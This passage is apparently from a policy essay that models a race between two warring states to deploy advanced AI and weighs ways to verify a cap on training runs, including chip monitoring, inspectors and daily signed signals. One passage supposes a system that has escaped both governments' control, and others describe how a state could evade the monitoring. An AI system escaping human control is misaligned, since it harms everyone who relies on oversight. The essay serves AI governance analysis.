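A government that thought a forbidden system would probably destroy it would hold back even without the threat of inspection, while one that dismissed the danger would weigh only the penalty and the chance of winning. Many leaders would probably be somewhere in between, worried but unable to estimate the risk. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the institute that published the draft treaty, such uncertainty could make them cautious, or it could make them assume the worst about the enemy and take risks first.

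Tan reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that even leaders who fully believe in the danger may ignore it. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the cost of deploying, $\pi$ the chance that the system is safe, and $D$ the cost to each player of a disaster. The winner takes the whole prize, but both suffer if the system is unsafe. A player who deploys first can expect

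$$\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

and a player who lets the rival deploy first can expect

$$-(1-\pi)D$$

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the player compares them. The player does better by deploying whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however large $D$ is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which a player deploys despite expecting a net loss.

Suppose the prize is worth 30, deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. Deploying is then worth −6 to B, and letting A deploy is worth −20, so B deploys. If each side would instead lose 1,000, the values become −186 and −200. B still deploys, because deploying is still better by 14.

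The result depends on the assumption that A deploys even if B holds back, so holding back does not make B safer. Tan defends this assumption by starting the model after the race has begun, and contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides choose before the race begins. In the RAND model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. Roussel and colleagues also found that two states would both pause if the disaster was bad enough.

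Suppose instead that A deploys with probability $r$ if B holds back, and that B gets zero if neither side deploys. Holding back is then worth $-r(1-\pi)D$ to B. When the harm from the disaster, $D$, is 100, B deploys only if it thinks A is more than 30% likely to deploy. The threshold rises to 93% when $D$ is 1,000. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal to a government that thinks its rival might hold back. B may well think this at the start of the war, since A has agreed to a cap. Tan's result is a better guide to what happens once B is convinced that A is cheating.

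Tan's basic model also assumes that both sides' systems are equally safe. Suppose instead that B's hurried project has a 70% chance of being safe and A's has 80%. If a disaster is valued at −100, deploying is worth −19 to B and letting A deploy is worth −20, so B slightly prefers to deploy. If a disaster is valued at −1,000, the figures are −289 and −200, and B would rather let A deploy. But if a government thinks its own engineers are the more careful ones, a worse disaster makes it keener to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". B's leaders will probably find it easier to believe that their own engineers are more careful than to believe that their enemy's are.

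A disaster harms both sides, but a penalty for cheating falls only on the cheat, so it doesn't cancel out. In the first example, where A is sure to deploy, a penalty greater than 14 makes B hold back if it is sure to be imposed, whether the harm from a disaster is 100 or 1,000. If a disaster would leave nobody to impose the penalty, B faces it only in the 80% of cases where the system is safe, so the penalty has to exceed 17.5. Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. Inspection after a war involves no such deposit, but the prospect of a penalty could still restrain a government that the danger alone would not, as long as that government expects to face the penalty.

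### What late discovery can still achieve

If the threat of inspection deters B, it does so before B builds the system, so deterrence doesn't depend on whether inspectors could undo the damage in month 25. But the irreversible harm is a reason not to rely on the threat alone. Stopping nine governments out of ten would be a good record for a limit on artillery, but a poor one for a limit on systems that could kill millions of people.

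If deterrence fails, inspectors can still look for copies. A search for the logged fingerprints would miss a model that B had compressed or trained a little further. The training transcripts are more useful, since engineers could compare the intermediate weights in them with any suspicious model they found. Searching every drive in B is hopeless, but a copy can't do anything until it runs on chips. Monitoring chips could therefore reveal a military that was using the model on a large scale. It could easily miss a single copy, because the trillion-weight model in the earlier example needs only about 13 H100 chips to hold it, which is below the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold. B would also have to keep its chip registers open for years after the ceasefire, and would probably demand the same of A.

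Getting B to stop using the system is partly a military problem. If B's air defences depend on it, B will need a replacement, or enough confidence in the ceasefire to go without one. A might have to withdraw some of its own systems at the same time. Two armies that still expect to fight each other are unlikely to agree to this, but they might do it in stages while they pull their troops back.

Late discovery can also help A make repairs. B's records may show which flaws the model found in A's power grid and what software it left there, so that A can fix the flaws and remove the software. B would want something in return for sharing these records, because it would be giving up weapons and showing A how B's intelligence services work.

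If the system has escaped, the two governments have a stronger reason to cooperate, because neither gains from a system that neither controls. Engineers could use the transcript to rebuild the model on isolated machines and study how it behaves, which might help them recognise it elsewhere. But B would have to report the escape to an enemy that may use the admission against it. B has the most reason to keep quiet in the first few days, when a report would help most. An incident channel like the one China and the United States agreed to set up would help if it kept working during a war. A and B could also promise not to use a report of an escape to choose targets, though B might not believe A.

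### Checks while the war continues

Checks during the war could find a run while A can still respond. They also reduce the penalty needed to deter B, as calculated earlier, but they have to happen about as often as B could complete a run.

Inspectors from a neutral state or an international body could make such visits. There is some precedent for international experts working in a war zone. In September 2022 the IAEA sent a team to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and it kept experts there through years of fighting nearby. Both armies had reason to fear an accident, and the team was there to monitor safety. But B would be more reluctant to admit visitors to a data centre that was helping it fight. B would have to trust them not to reveal the building's location, and A would have to hold its fire while they travelled. A would also worry that B was keeping inspectors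 in the building to protect it from attack. Few neutral states have the necessary experts, and some of those that do may depend on A or B for chips or protection.

Automatic signals would avoid some of these problems, since nobody would have to cross a front line. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty works entirely from a distance, as Panda notes. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, explains in a discussion of warhead monitoring that a passive seal shows only whether someone has broken it, while active tags and fixed monitors can provide a fuller record. B's chips might send a neutral office a short signed message every day to confirm that no run had passed the cap. The hardware would have to resist tampering by B, the lines would have to survive A's bombing, and B would have to keep permitting the messages. (Even in peacetime, the IAEA can receive data remotely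 from a country only if its government allows it.)

B could switch off the signal and start a run, but A would know within days that something had changed. However, a power cut also stops the signal, and A may have caused the power cut itself. If A treats every silence as cheating, it could abandon the cap or bomb a data centre when B has done nothing wrong, but ignoring silences would let B train whatever it likes during them. AI Frontiers warns about both errors in peacetime, when a missed breakthrough could give a rival dominance and a false alarm could provoke needless sabotage. A and B could agree that after, say, ten days of silence, B must either restore the signal or send randomly chosen chips to the neutral office for testing. This would be a version of Daley's quick challenge procedure, and B could follow it without letting anyone into the building.

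The messages might also reveal more than B intends. Daley warns that even combined reports on chip use can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages can show how reliable a country's computing is. In a war, A could learn from the outages which of its strikes had worked. The neutral office could reduce this risk by keeping the messages to itself and telling A only once a month whether B had complied. But A would have to trust the office, and B would have to believe that the office's records were safe from A's hackers. A would also learn of a violation later than it would with daily answers.

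What A learns could also make the race worse. Tan expects good monitoring to restore caution when it shows that a rival is far from deploying. If it shows that the rival is close, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system of its own. This is another reason to report only whether B has kept to the cap. If A learns that B has broken the cap, it may respond with a run of its own or attack the data centre. A warning is useful because it allows A to respond in these ways, but doing so could also make the war more dangerous.

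A and B would need to have all this working before the war, because they are unlikely to let each other's engineers install equipment once fighting starts. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks that is too long for AI. If A and B have time to prepare only one wartime check, the automatic signal looks more realistic than visits, because B could keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres and still give A some warning.
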